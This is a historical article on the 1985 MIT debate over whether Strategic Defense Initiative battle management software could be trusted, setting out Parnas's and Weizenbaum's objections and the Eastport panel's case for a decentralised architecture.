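# The 1985 MIT debate on whether "Star Wars" missile-defence software could be trusted

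## Star Wars, the computing panel and the debate at MIT

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme to find a defence against nuclear ballistic missiles. It grew out of a speech President Ronald Reagan gave in March 1983. Critics nicknamed it "Star Wars" because much of the proposed hardware would have flown in orbit. A new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran the programme. The United States never built the space-based shield, but the plan set off a long public argument among computer scientists about whether anyone could write the software for such a system and have good reason to trust it.

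In October 1985 four computer scientists debated the "Star Wars" software before an audience at MIT. David Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum said that nobody could justifiably trust the software. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen said that engineers could design a system that would work. Cohen chaired the panel that the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had hired to study the computing, and Seitz was a member. Parnas had also been a member until he resigned that June.

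Reagan's speech offered a way out of mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower holds back from a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. In a paper held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)*, a folder of White House files, Parnas wrote that the president had called for a long-term research programme with the ultimate goal of eliminating the threat from nuclear missiles, and had asked scientists for the means of making the weapons "impotent and obsolete". The two sides at MIT took different parts of that request as the goal.

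### What the software had to do

The defender's target and available time change with each phase of a long-range missile's flight. During the boost phase, which lasts a few minutes, the engines' flame is easy to see from space. Next, the missile's upper section, the "bus", releases its warheads one by one, along with decoys. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. With no air to slow the lighter objects, a cheap decoy follows the same path as a real warhead. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows the decoys more than the warheads, so the defender can tell them apart, but by then perhaps 40 seconds remain.

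Battle management software would have run the defence through all of this. Mohr (1985) listed its tasks in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. The computers would help sensors in space detect and count the launches, tell decoys from warheads, calculate trajectories and track the targets. They would aim the beams or projectiles, judge which shots had hit, and aim again. The whole attack might last 30 minutes.

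James Ionson, SDIO's director of science and technology, gave figures for the phases in a talk at MIT in October 1985. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he began with 1,400 Soviet missiles carrying ten warheads each and assigned each phase its own layer of defence.

| Phase | Duration, by Ionson's account | Share stopped | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5 minutes | 90% | 140 missiles |
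| Release of warheads | 5 minutes | 80% | 280 of 1,400 warheads |
| Midcourse | 30 minutes | 70% | 84 warheads |
| Start of re-entry | 3 minutes | 80% | 17 warheads |
| Inside the atmosphere | – | 95% | about one warhead |

Ionson described the result as an 85 per cent chance that only one warhead would escape. He appears to have mistaken an average for a probability, since 17 warheads multiplied by a 5 per cent failure rate gives an average of 0.85 warheads getting through. If the last 17 interceptions succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping every warhead is about 42 per cent (0.95 to the seventeenth power), and the chance of letting through at most one is about 79 per cent.

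Planners cared so much about the boost phase because, as the table shows, a missile destroyed there takes ten warheads with it. If the first layer stopped 80 per cent instead of 90, every later figure would double. Ionson warned that the results depended on the size of the attack, and Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist who replied to the talk, called the percentages purely hypothetical. Multiplying them is also valid only if a fault in one layer leaves the others unaffected. Software that runs through every layer is an obvious place for a shared failure, in which one fault disables many parts at once.

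### The panel and the resignation

In 1985 SDIO assembled a Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which later took the name Eastport Study Group. Mohr counted nine scientists paid $1,000 a day, while the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* gave the number as ten. The panel's report to the director of SDIO, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), lists among its participants Seitz, Richard Lipton of Princeton, Alan Smith of the University of California, Bijoy Chatterjee of the electronics firm ESL, two officials of the Office of Naval Research and a retired Air Force general.

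Parnas received an invitation in May and a letter of appointment dated 5 June. He went to one meeting. On 28 June he wrote to James Offutt, the naval officer at SDIO responsible for battle management, that he could not in good conscience "accept further payment for useless effort". He gave two reasons in the letter, which the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library holds: that the kinds of system under consideration could not reach the stated goals, and that SDIO was the wrong body to manage the research, so most of the money would be wasted.

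He enclosed eight short papers on the general unreliability of software, the particular difficulties of SDI, the weaknesses of conventional methods and of research meant to improve them, artificial intelligence, automatic programming, program verification and the management of research. Program verification is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do.

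Parnas insisted in the letter that politics had nothing to do with it, since he had worked on military software for years and had no objection to weapons research as such. He wrote that at the first meeting he could see the dollar figures "dazzling everyone involved", and that several speakers could not hide their delight at the technical puzzles. He added that he liked both money and puzzles himself, and predicted that SDIO would easily find experts to contradict him. His remark about motives may have been fair, but it has no bearing on whether those experts were right.

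On 2 July Parnas sent the letter and papers to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. Mohr's article appeared ten days later. Offutt told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming methods would not be reliable enough, but said that SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to look for new ones. He also believed that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Seitz mildly disagreed with Parnas in public that same week. "I'm not convinced that it's either feasible or infeasible," he told the Los Angeles Times, which called Parnas's resignation the first known case of a scientist quitting SDIO's service. So Seitz started out undecided, and during the panel's work he moved towards the case he made at MIT.

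Jim Horning, a computer scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, saw some of that work when he spent 13 August with the panel in Marina del Rey, California. Neumann (1985) published his account in the electronic digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. Horning found the members neither fools nor charlatans. They already agreed with Parnas that existing techniques could not produce the software described in the Fletcher Report, an earlier government study whose fifth volume laid out a model battle management system. They spoke with contempt of work at an Air Force laboratory that had followed the study closely and estimated 24.61 million lines of code. They kept going because they thought they might be able to change the problem into one that could be solved.

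The panel's faith in money startled Horning. Members expected satellite launches alone to cost more than $500 billion, and believed that a budget of that size could overcome any technical obstacle. Horning answered that every tenfold increase in the size of a program brings new problems, so success with a million lines of code is little evidence that ten million will work. He thought only Seitz and Chatterjee fully understood why. Seitz said he would not be satisfied with a report that failed to address Parnas's objections, and gave the panel another critical paper to read. Lipton was more impatient, and asked how critics could call a proposal impossible before the panel had decided what to propose.

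By then the quarrel had spread through the profession. Jon Jacky had explained the software problem to general readers before Parnas raised it, in the June issue of The Atlantic, but Parnas's resignation tied the issue to a person and an event. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, complained on Stanford's electronic bulletin boards that opponents of SDI were claiming an authority that computer science did not justify. Parnas replied that McCarthy had criticised papers he had not read. The organisers of a software engineering conference in London scheduled a discussion for 30 August between Parnas and Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's best-known operating system.

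The papers also reached the White House, where on 20 September Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff forwarded the resignation letter and some of the enclosures to John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, who had a particular interest in SDI's software. American Scientist printed the full set of essays for the general public in its autumn issue. *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (Parnas, 1985) brought them to software engineers in October.

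### The debate

According to The Tech, SDI research made up a quarter of the $300 million annual budget of Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's defence research centre. Earlier in the year, Ionson had said that academic participation would lend SDI "prestige and credibility" and help persuade Congress to spend more on it. Physics Today, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, reported that MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected to what he saw as an attempt to extract an endorsement from the university. Weizenbaum and other faculty members shared his concern.

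The debate's sponsor, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), also had a position. Its members worked in computing and worried about how their work was used, especially by the military. CPSR still gave SDI's defenders half the platform, and it set a narrower question than whether SDI was wise: "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?"

The evidence dates the debate only to October 1985. CPSR's Boston chapter also co-sponsored the forum at which Ionson spoke on Monday 21 October. But The Tech's report of the forum names three respondents from MIT and none of the four debaters, so it does not establish that the computing debate was part of the same event.

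Parnas, one of the speakers, was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada. He was best known for "information hiding", the principle that each part of a program should hide its inner workings so that programmers can change one part without disrupting the rest. Wordyard (2007), a blog on software and its history, describes the idea as a foundation of modern object-oriented programming. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had helped develop the flight software of the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, so he knew weapons programs first-hand.

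Weizenbaum, an MIT professor, had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation, and then *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what people should not hand over to computers. He had never served on the panel. Seitz, a hardware designer at the California Institute of Technology, had invented the Cosmic Cube, a computer made of many small processors working in parallel. Cohen, of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, had helped develop ways to carry speech over computer networks. He chaired the panel, so he could speak for its conclusions with more authority than anyone else in the room.

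Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, moderated. He opened by describing the area the sensors would have to watch, how long an attack would last, and how many missiles, warheads and decoys it would involve. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), an article on teaching the debate to students, notes that people in the audience laughed when Dertouzos mentioned that planners expected the system to keep "a consistent distributed database" of the missiles it was tracking.

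A distributed database keeps its records on many machines, which in a missile defence system would be satellites and ground stations. To keep the copies consistent, the machines must exchange messages whenever a record changes. That takes time, of which the defence had very little, and working links, which an enemy would try to cut. The more tightly the parts of the defence are coordinated, the more they need to know from one another. A part that loses contact can carry on alone if coordination is loose, but may be useless if it is tight. The panel's own proposal depended largely on this choice.

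Parnas spoke first, then Weizenbaum, Seitz and Cohen. Bowyer outlines the four talks in *Video Review*. Parnas argued that nobody could know the system would work when needed, and that SDI would leave the United States weaker. Weizenbaum said that programmers cannot write software for a system whose specification they cannot know in advance. Seitz said that feasibility depended on the architecture, the plan for dividing a system into parts, and he sketched a hierarchical one. Cohen spent part of his time rebutting Parnas's papers and suggested that the software's sheer size might be turned into an advantage. Each speaker then replied to the others before the audience asked questions.

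Neither side surprised the other. Parnas's papers had been circulating for months, and Seitz quoted from the panel's report. Bowyer treats that report as already published, but its title page is dated December 1985, so Seitz was probably quoting a text that most of the audience had not seen.

CPSR's Boston chapter made the fullest record of the evening, a videotape of about two hours, and Bowyer took clips from it for his course. Jacky was in the audience and wrote a report for the Fall 1985 issue of the CPSR Newsletter. Jacky (2023) recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a web page that collects his old articles, that the New York Times also covered the debate, and that his own report has more of what the speakers said and how the audience responded. CPSR's papers, including its newsletters, are now at Stanford University, whose *Guide to the Computer Professionals for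 Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019) lists 96 boxes of them.

The argument soon continued elsewhere, and accounts of the different events are easy to mix up. Parnas and Cohen faced each other again before a Senate subcommittee on 3 December, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. On 19 December Stanford held a debate under almost the same title as MIT's. Lipton and Simon Worden, an SDIO official, defended the programme there against Parnas and the physicist Richard Garwin, according to a spectator's account in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985). Parnas was the only one of the four MIT speakers on the Stanford panel.

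## The case against: why Parnas and Weizenbaum said the software could not be trusted

Parnas repeated arguments at Stanford in December that he had already made at MIT and in his resignation papers, according to the Arms-Discussion Digest. The papers are therefore a good guide to what the MIT audience heard. They begin with the question of why software fails so much more often than other engineered products.

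### Why software is hard to trust

Unlike most products, software often comes with a disclaimer of warranty. Parnas wrote that the public tends to blame serious bugs on inept programmers, but that even the most competent programmers in the world cannot avoid them, partly for mathematical reasons.

Traditional engineering deals mainly with analogue systems, whose behaviour can be described with continuous functions, so a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. An engineer who has loaded a beam with 10 tonnes and then with 11 can be fairly sure what it will do at 10.5, as long as the beam stays within its normal operating range. Parnas overstated this when he said that these systems can contain "no hidden surprises", since the equations of the weather are continuous and small differences still grow until they ruin the forecast. But for most of the structures and circuits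 that engineers build, a modest number of tests covers a wide range of conditions.

Programs are discrete systems, which means they jump between separate states. Each state is one combination of all the values the program is storing. Suppose a tracking program classes an object as a warhead whenever its measured temperature exceeds some threshold. A change in the last decimal place of that temperature can then turn "ignore" into "shoot", and testing the program on one side of the threshold doesn't show how it will behave on the other.

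Engineers can test every state of a discrete system that has few of them, but a large program has far too many states to test. A hundred yes-or-no values have 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Computer hardware also has enormous numbers of states, yet serious design errors in it are uncommon. Parnas attributed this to repetition. To add two 32-bit numbers, for example, a designer can chain together 32 copies of a small circuit that adds a single column. That circuit has three inputs, so eight tests cover it completely, and the designer then has to check only how the copies connect. Programmers seldom have a good reason to write the same piece repeatedly, so they cannot reduce the testing in this way.

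Programmers can divide a program into small modules and analyse each one. Parnas had made his name with a method for doing this, and he thought it clearly helped. But the modules interact, and he believed that nobody could follow all the conditions that might result. Mathematical logic can deal with functions that are not continuous, and many researchers hoped to use it to analyse software as engineers use calculus to analyse bridges. But in 1985 the formulas describing a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

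Parnas said that programmers produce usable software by trial and error. Herbert Lin, a research fellow at MIT, similarly told Mohr that "no program works the first time." According to Parnas, programmers learn to "think like a computer", writing down each step the machine should take, in order. This works for small problems. Once the program has branches and loops, the programmer must remember every route by which the machine could have reached each point, and eventually gets one wrong. With several computers running at once, there is no longer a single sequence to think through. Programmers therefore spend at least as long testing and correcting software as writing it. Managers release the product when the rate of new errors falls to a level they can accept, and users learn to avoid the remaining bugs.

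### Six properties of battle management software

All this applies to any large program. Parnas then listed six properties of battle management software that made matters worse, and drew a consequence from each.

Parnas first argued that programmers cannot write software to aim weapons without making assumptions about the targets. Those assumptions determine how the program recognises a target, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. But the Soviet Union would choose the missiles and decoys, and could change some of them on the day of the attack. He expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result.

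The defender could not know in advance which of its own sensors, weapons and links would still be working, because an attacker would jam or destroy parts of the network. Engineers write "fail-soft" software, which carries on at a reduced level when components break. But Parnas had seen it succeed only under four conditions, none of which he thought battle management met: past experience showed which failures to expect, the failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had capacity to spare, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

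How well a group of defence platforms works depends greatly on whether they fail independently. Martin Moore, a reader of the electronic digest on computer risks, gave an example in *RISKS-1.10* (Neumann, 1985). In it, 100 platforms face a new Soviet trick for hiding missiles. If the trick fools one platform, it has a 70 per cent chance of fooling each of the others. There is then only about an even chance that 30 or more platforms will respond correctly. If each platform instead failed independently 5 per cent of the time, at least 85 of the 100 would almost certainly work.

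Parnas also argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. He knew of no large software system that had gone into service without such tests. Even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft required long trials on the ground and then in flight, and bugs still appeared in combat. Offutt was relying on computer simulation instead, but a simulation contains only the decoys its programmers have thought of, so it cannot reveal a mistake in their assumptions about the enemy.

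There would also be no time during a war to find a bug, fix it and check the fix. Parnas argued that software becomes reliable only through corrections made in use. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and in Vietnam, soldiers' trucks that carried computers had debugging notes on the walls. In the essays he submitted in June, which are held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, Parnas wrote that the war would last 30 minutes. The printed version gives 30 to 90 minutes, which is still too short for such repairs.

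Deadlines were a separate difficulty, because an aiming point calculated after the missile has passed is useless. Programmers usually handle such deadlines by working out the heaviest load the system could face and building a timetable for it into the program. In this system, the load would depend on how many objects the enemy launched, and the computing power available would depend on how much of the network survived. Parnas said that nobody could predict even the worst case with confidence, and without that prediction nobody could show that the program would keep to its timetable.

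Finally, the system would combine many sensors and weapons, most of which would need large programs of their own. Different teams would keep changing those programs for years. In Parnas's experience, software becomes harder to build as it grows, as more of its parts change independently, and as programmers have to define more interfaces between the parts.

### What the argument proves

Stripped of its examples, Parnas's reasoning comes to this:

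1. Large programs contain serious errors when programmers first write them, and programmers find enough of those errors only through realistic testing and use.
2. Nobody can test battle management software realistically before a nuclear attack, or correct it during one.
3. No other method gives enough assurance to take the place of testing and use.
4. So nobody could ever have good reason to be confident that the software would work.

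Parnas said of the software that "it is absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed", according to Bowyer's transcription of the MIT video. This is a weaker claim than saying the software could not work, since a system might perform perfectly the first time. McCarthy, the artificial intelligence researcher who had attacked the critics of SDI, told reporters that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging a program for any particular task. Parnas could have agreed that this program could be written, but he questioned how anyone would debug it and know when they had finished.

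Parnas sometimes went further than saying the software could not be trusted. His resignation letter called SDI's goals unattainable, and at Stanford he said that human beings cannot get software right before they test it. The claim about goals follows from the lack of trust if the goal is the one Reagan announced, to make nuclear weapons obsolete, because a government would have to trust the shield enough to give up its own missiles. Parnas told Mohr he was most troubled that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". He expected the United States to keep relying on its offensive weapons as if the shield were not there, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as if it worked and would respond in ways that were bad for the United States. He therefore said at MIT that SDI would leave the country weaker.

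John Shore, another contributor to the RISKS digest, wrote that even if the system were perfect, nobody could establish this, so it made no sense to promise to dismantle American missiles in exchange for a shield. McCarthy thought that even partial protection was worth having, and that uncertainty about a new weapon had always given both superpowers a reason to wait. Parnas's conclusion is a much weaker objection to a defence that only has to stop some missiles or make an attacker hesitate.

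The argument also depends very little on the program's size. Parnas predicted that this would be the largest software project ever attempted, but added that its other characteristics would make it harder than earlier systems "independent of size". The argument requires only that the program be too large for anyone to check every case, and programs reach that point long before ten million lines. A much smaller program would still face unknown decoys and go untested until the war. Parnas applied his criticisms to decentralised designs as well as centralised ones, as Gordon reported when he appeared before the Senate subcommittee.

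### Why he expected no rescue from new methods

SDIO was counting on new methods, so Parnas's case rests largely on his claim that nothing could replace testing and use. He devoted four of his eight essays to methods that others hoped could replace them.

Parnas had first-hand experience of the first of them, software engineering. In 1977 two Navy research centres asked him to show that the methods he and other academics recommended would work on a real military program. He was to build a second version of an existing program so that the Navy could compare the two. The Navy expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. His team had shown that it could write complete requirements, divide the system into modules, specify each module precisely and document everything formally. It had not yet shown that these steps led to reliable code that was fast and small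 enough to use.

Parnas also learned from the project how much good design depends on having built something similar before. His team had unexpected trouble with a module meant to hide the mathematical model of the Earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had designed one like it. A missile defence would consist largely of such first attempts. Parnas wrote that he was "not a modest man" but could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted. He did not expect another 20 years of research to change that.

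Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". The first, which he called "AI-1", was the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. He admired some of this work but found no common technique in it that an engineer could apply to missile defence. He observed that once people understand how a program solves such a problem, they stop calling it artificial intelligence.

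"AI-2" meant studying human experts and turning their rules of thumb into a program. Parnas distrusted this approach far more. The rules that people report tend to be incomplete and inconsistent, so programmers keep adding new ones as they find cases that the old ones get wrong. This makes the program's behaviour hard to predict, which is a serious flaw in a defence that nobody can test. There were also no experts to study, since nobody had ever fought off a mass missile attack.

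Parnas thought automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program, was largely a new name for an old activity. In the 1940s the phrase described software that turned short written codes into machine instructions. Later it described compilers, which translate more readable programming languages. Each time, he argued, it meant programming in a higher-level language than was previously available. Such a language saves labour and prevents some mistakes, but somebody still has to tell the computer what the defence should do.

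Parnas had two main reasons for doubting program verification, which looked like the best candidate because a proof can cover every possible state without testing each one. First, the proofs he had seen dealt with programs of well under 500 lines, and a program of one million lines is at least 2,000 times as long, though better tools might close that gap. Second, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and battle management had no adequate specification. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, a program that follows it perfectly will shoot at the wrong objects.

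McCarthy disagreed. He wrote that if the physics allowed a good defence, people could write and verify the programs, though it would take dedicated work. He expected computer-checked proofs to play some part. He also wanted programmers to identify the most harmful potential bugs and concentrate on those, and to have many people review the critical sections. These are sensible ways to reduce errors, but programmers using them still wouldn't know what Soviet decoys would look like.

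Parnas's last essay addressed the argument that SDI deserved its money because it would produce good research even if it never produced a defence. He called military funding of computer science inefficient and ineffective. He was blunter in his letter to Offutt, writing that the money would "enrich some personally" and give others generous support for their own projects. He said almost everyone he knew in the military-industrial complex saw SDI as a new "pot of gold". He also said that the panel lacked the right membership, a clear charter and adequate information. He meant this as a warning that SDIO would struggle to find unbiased advice, and he did not accuse any panel member by name.

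### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum spoke alongside Parnas at MIT but had different concerns. His technical argument was that programmers cannot know the specifications in advance. This overlaps with Parnas's point about unknown targets, but Weizenbaum went further and said that nobody can write the software at all. Programmers often write software for conditions they know only in part, by allowing for a range of possibilities. They could do the same for missile defence, but they could not know whether the enemy's choices would fall within that range. Revised this way, Weizenbaum's argument becomes the same as Parnas's, that the program could exist but nobody could justifiably rely on it.

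Weizenbaum's deeper objection was that people used computers to avoid facing underlying problems, and it had little to do with whether the software would work. In an April 1985 interview with MIT's student newspaper, he called the computer "a solution looking for a problem" (ben-Aaron, 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*). He said schools were buying computers when they should have been asking why children could not read. The answer might be that the children came to school hungry, and it was more comfortable to install machines than to face that. He had also helped design the first computer banking system in the United States, and he now thought it had spared the banks from having to reorganise.

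Weizenbaum's message to the risks digest that summer drew several replies. McCarthy summed up Weizenbaum's complaint as that SDI "attempts a technological solution to a problem that should be solved morally". He answered that moral progress is slow, and that people have mostly solved moral problems by turning them partly into technological ones. He gave contraception as an example of a technology that had greatly reduced human unhappiness. This is a good argument against a general distrust of technical solutions but a weaker defence of SDI, because an opposing government could build missiles designed to defeat SDI, and contraception faced no such adversary.

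Weizenbaum also objected to military computing as such. He told ben-Aaron that people should stop saying computers were involved with "defense", or even "the military", and say they were involved with killing people. He rejected the excuse that scientists cannot know how others will use their inventions. In a society where the military paid for most computer research, he said, they knew perfectly well. He thought most doctors would refuse to work on germ warfare even if promised useful medicines as a by-product, and he wanted engineers to take a similar stand. He traced his concern partly to the behaviour of German academics under Hitler, which weighed on him as a native of Germany.

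That spring Science for the People, a magazine for politically radical scientists, printed a talk in which he applied this view to the Strategic Computing programme. This was a separate Pentagon plan to spend $600 million over five years on artificial intelligence for an unmanned combat vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle management system for aircraft carrier fleets. He called the vehicle "a traveling free fire zone". He also worried about what the money would do to universities. A student who wanted to work on something with no military use might still find funds, he said, but would struggle to find a supervisor with time.

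Parnas replied to Weizenbaum on 5 September, and Neumann (1985) published the message in *RISKS-1.6* the next day. Parnas found "a great deal of truth and wisdom" in what Weizenbaum had written, and agreed that the world needed solutions outside technology, since technology was unlikely to settle a contest with an equally sophisticated opponent. But he thought Weizenbaum had missed why SDI was dangerous. Parnas saw nothing wrong with the aim of making missiles obsolete, and thought everyone should want an impenetrable shield over every city. He argued that SDI would feed the arms race because it could not provide such a shield, so supporters of disarmament and supporters of armament could oppose it together.

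If someone had proved that the shield worked, Parnas's objection would no longer have applied, but most of Weizenbaum's would have. Parnas was still a consultant to the Navy when he sent that reply, and he had spent years working on software for an attack aircraft. Weizenbaum wanted his colleagues to describe that sort of work as killing people.

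## The case for: how Seitz and Cohen said a workable system could be designed

Seitz and Cohen accepted most of what Parnas said about large programs but disagreed with his conclusion, because they thought engineers could choose a kind of defence that placed much lower demands on its software. The fullest statement of their case is the report the panel finished in December 1985. In the acknowledgements, Cohen credits Seitz with turning the members' separate chapters into a coherent whole, so the report is a good guide to what Seitz argued at MIT.

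### What the panel conceded

The Eastport Study Group wrote that battle management software would contain errors simply because of its size. It expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines without a mistake. It told SDIO not to count on a "magic bullet", and said that automatic programming, program verification and artificial intelligence would not be enough by themselves. Parnas had dismissed the same three methods in his essays. The panel also doubted that new methods would reach the people who needed them, since many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were "literally decades behind the state of the art".

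The panel was just as critical of the designs SDIO had already paid for. Contractors had carried out ten studies of possible systems earlier that year. The panel reviewed several and found that they put enough sensors and weapons in the right places. But it did not consider the designs feasible, because they needed excessively sophisticated software that nobody could adequately test. The contractors had arranged the hardware first and treated battle management as an extra that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total. They had also followed the Fletcher Report's model too closely. That model gave every sensor and weapon all the information that might be relevant to it. It was useful for estimating how much computing a defence might need, but the Fletcher study group had warned that it was not a design manual.

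The panel concluded that technology which could be developed "within the next several years" would be able to handle the software, provided that SDIO chose the right architecture. According to Bowyer, Seitz quoted the panel at MIT as saying that feasibility depended much more on the architecture than on the choice of software engineering techniques. Whether an imperfect defence would be worth having was a separate question. Cohen and Seitz (1986) later replied to critics, in *Star Wars Software*, that proposing national policy had never been the panel's job.

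### A hierarchy of battle groups

Seitz proposed a hierarchy much like a military chain of command, with the human command authority at the top and sensors and weapons at the bottom. The bottom level would use fairly conventional software for jobs such as pointing a telescope and processing its images. A program one level up might order a sensor to search an area for a certain kind of heat source, and the sensor would return a few measurements instead of a picture. Each level would condense the information it passed up and add detail to the orders it passed down.

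Satellites near one another would form a "battle group", whose membership would change as their orbits carried them apart. The Eastport Study Group described one such group, a few hundred kilometres across, passing over a launch area at the start of an attack. Its sensors might exchange data every 10 milliseconds, because several views of a missile fix its position better than one. The group would send only a summary to the higher levels, which might update their picture once a second. The panel's general rule was that the time available for coordination grows with distance. Missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so a platform has no immediate use for details of events beyond its reach.

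Here the panel deliberately broke with the usual picture of the system. In September 1985 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had written that a "Star Wars" defence would need to respond as "a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions on a timetable measured in milliseconds. The panel pointed out that no army coordinates every soldier's actions through the commander-in-chief.

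It also removed the need for the "consistent distributed database" that made the MIT audience laugh. A bank needs something like that because it must record every transaction in order, and if it loses even a small one, its accounts are wrong from then on. A missile defence doesn't need tracks more than 30 minutes old, and a platform that loses its records can rebuild them from fresh sensor data. Some panel members suggested that missile defence might therefore be easier than banking, according to Horning's notes of his day with the panel, printed in *RISKS-1.2* (Neumann, 1985). A simple program could monitor each platform and restart it whenever something went wrong, and designers could include plenty of spare hardware.

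Loosely coordinated platforms can waste shots, since two may fire at one missile while another escapes. The panel studied this problem for the boost phase, with each platform choosing its own targets from local sensor data. Its analysis and simulations indicated that the platforms would need only about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones to destroy the same number of missiles. If that is right, SDIO could use much simpler software by supplying about a fifth more ammunition.

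The panel called this analysis preliminary, and the result depends on how well the platforms divide the targets among themselves. If every shot destroys its target but each platform picks targets blindly at random, destroying 90 per cent of the missiles takes about 2.3 shots per missile launched, compared with 0.9 under perfect coordination. To get close to 20 per cent, platforms must avoid most of the duplication without being told to, perhaps by shooting at the nearest missile and detecting which ones have already been destroyed.

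The panel expected planners to be tempted to economise on expensive weapons by writing cleverer programs, since software would account for at most a few per cent of the total cost. The panel told SDIO to resist this consistently. It preferred simple "brute-force" methods running on fast computers, because programmers make most of their mistakes when they try to optimise performance.

Some coordination was still necessary. Human commanders needed firm control over the release of weapons, and neighbouring sensors had to combine their data quickly. The defence would also work better if, during midcourse, it predicted where the warheads were heading and thinned out any large concentration before the terminal phase. The panel thought this could substantially reduce the number that got through, but admitted that such coordination was difficult to test directly and that SDIO would have to rely on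 simulations. The panel's best argument about testing therefore did not cover one of the software's more valuable jobs.

### Testing the parts to judge the whole

The Eastport Study Group agreed with Parnas that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war, but replied that people trusted the American nuclear force even though nobody could test all of that either. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume that about 80 per cent of such missiles would do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction doesn't generally cause another's. Twenty tests leave a wide margin of error (the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent), but further tests would narrow it. The panel wanted to judge battle groups in the same way. If each group works when tested alone, and none depends on the others, the whole defence should work.

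Simulation would supplement these tests. Engineers would run the actual battle management software against thousands of imagined attacks, some of them devised by "red teams" playing the enemy. They would also do what the panel called "in-line" testing, sending simulated data to satellites already in orbit and checking the responses. Horning heard a suggestion to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and observe it. His notes also include the objection that this would leave the important modes untested.

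The panel thought simulation could largely replace traditional testing if SDIO did it more thoroughly than anyone had before. It wanted several simulators so that engineers could check each against the others. But it also wanted them to use the same models, so that similar inputs would give similar results. If those models misrepresented a Soviet decoy, every simulator would contain the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

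The panel recommended making up for the missing specification by building several competing prototypes, each beginning with about 25 person-years of work. It regarded a prototype as a draft of the specification, which programmers could revise when a simulation exposed an error or a gap. This is a sensible way to find out what commanders want and what designers have overlooked, but it would reveal less about what the Soviet Union was planning.

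The panel also wanted software that could tolerate its own errors. A program could check that a result was physically reasonable, or reject an attempt to add metres to grams. It could also track the uncertainty in its results. A count of 600 launches, give or take 4, would mean that independent sensors largely agreed, while a margin of 400 would be a warning that something was wrong with them. Different companies would supply different platforms, so one company's mistake would be unlikely to recur on another company's platform.

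Cohen probably had this sort of redundancy in mind when he suggested at MIT that the software's size could be "an asset rather than a liability", as Bowyer quotes him. The panel had wondered whether 40,000 satellites of 100 kilograms each might be better than 400 satellites of 10,000 kilograms. If each satellite has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the rest, the number still working out of 40,000 will almost certainly be within 250 of the expected 36,000. With 400 satellites, the uncertainty is ten times as large relative to the total, so the bigger system is more predictable even though it contains more faults.

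All of this depends on the failures being independent, and even a small risk of shared failure can make the calculation wrong. In a hypothetical example, three layers of defence each stop 80 per cent of the warheads that reach them. If the layers fail independently, 0.8 per cent of the warheads get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 72 in an attack with 9,000, roughly the Soviet arsenal at the time.

If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure that disables all three layers, the expected leakage becomes 0.95 × 0.8 per cent plus 0.05 × 100 per cent, or about 5.8 per cent. In 19 cases out of 20 the defence still lets through about 72 warheads, but in the other it lets through all 9,000. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the expected leakage only to 5.2 per cent.

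Testing each layer separately would not show whether the layers fail at the same time. If the fault appears only in a real attack, perhaps because of a decoy nobody foresaw, each layer will stop 80 per cent in its tests and appear to work as designed. Even if the fault appeared in 5 per cent of the tests, each layer would score 76 per cent, and an engineer who assumed independence would predict a leakage of about 1.4 per cent, a quarter of the true figure.

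The Eastport Study Group relied on diversity to prevent this, but companies that receive the same wrong description of a decoy can all make the same mistake. The panel recognised a version of the problem when it discussed having several teams write the same program and using a procedure to choose among their answers. It recommended research into how often programmers make the same errors, because a strong tendency to do so would be a reason not to use the technique. The panel's own case for diversity similarly depended on companies not being prone to the same errors.

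When Lipton debated Parnas at Stanford on 19 December, he took decentralisation further than Seitz had. According to the Arms-Discussion Digest, he proposed having no central management system. Each platform would have its own sensors, weapons and computers, and would treat messages from the others as advice. Different vendors could write the software, and he said that one platform could even run software written by the KGB. He compared this with the American banking system, which consists of autonomous parts, works reasonably well and has never been tested as a whole.

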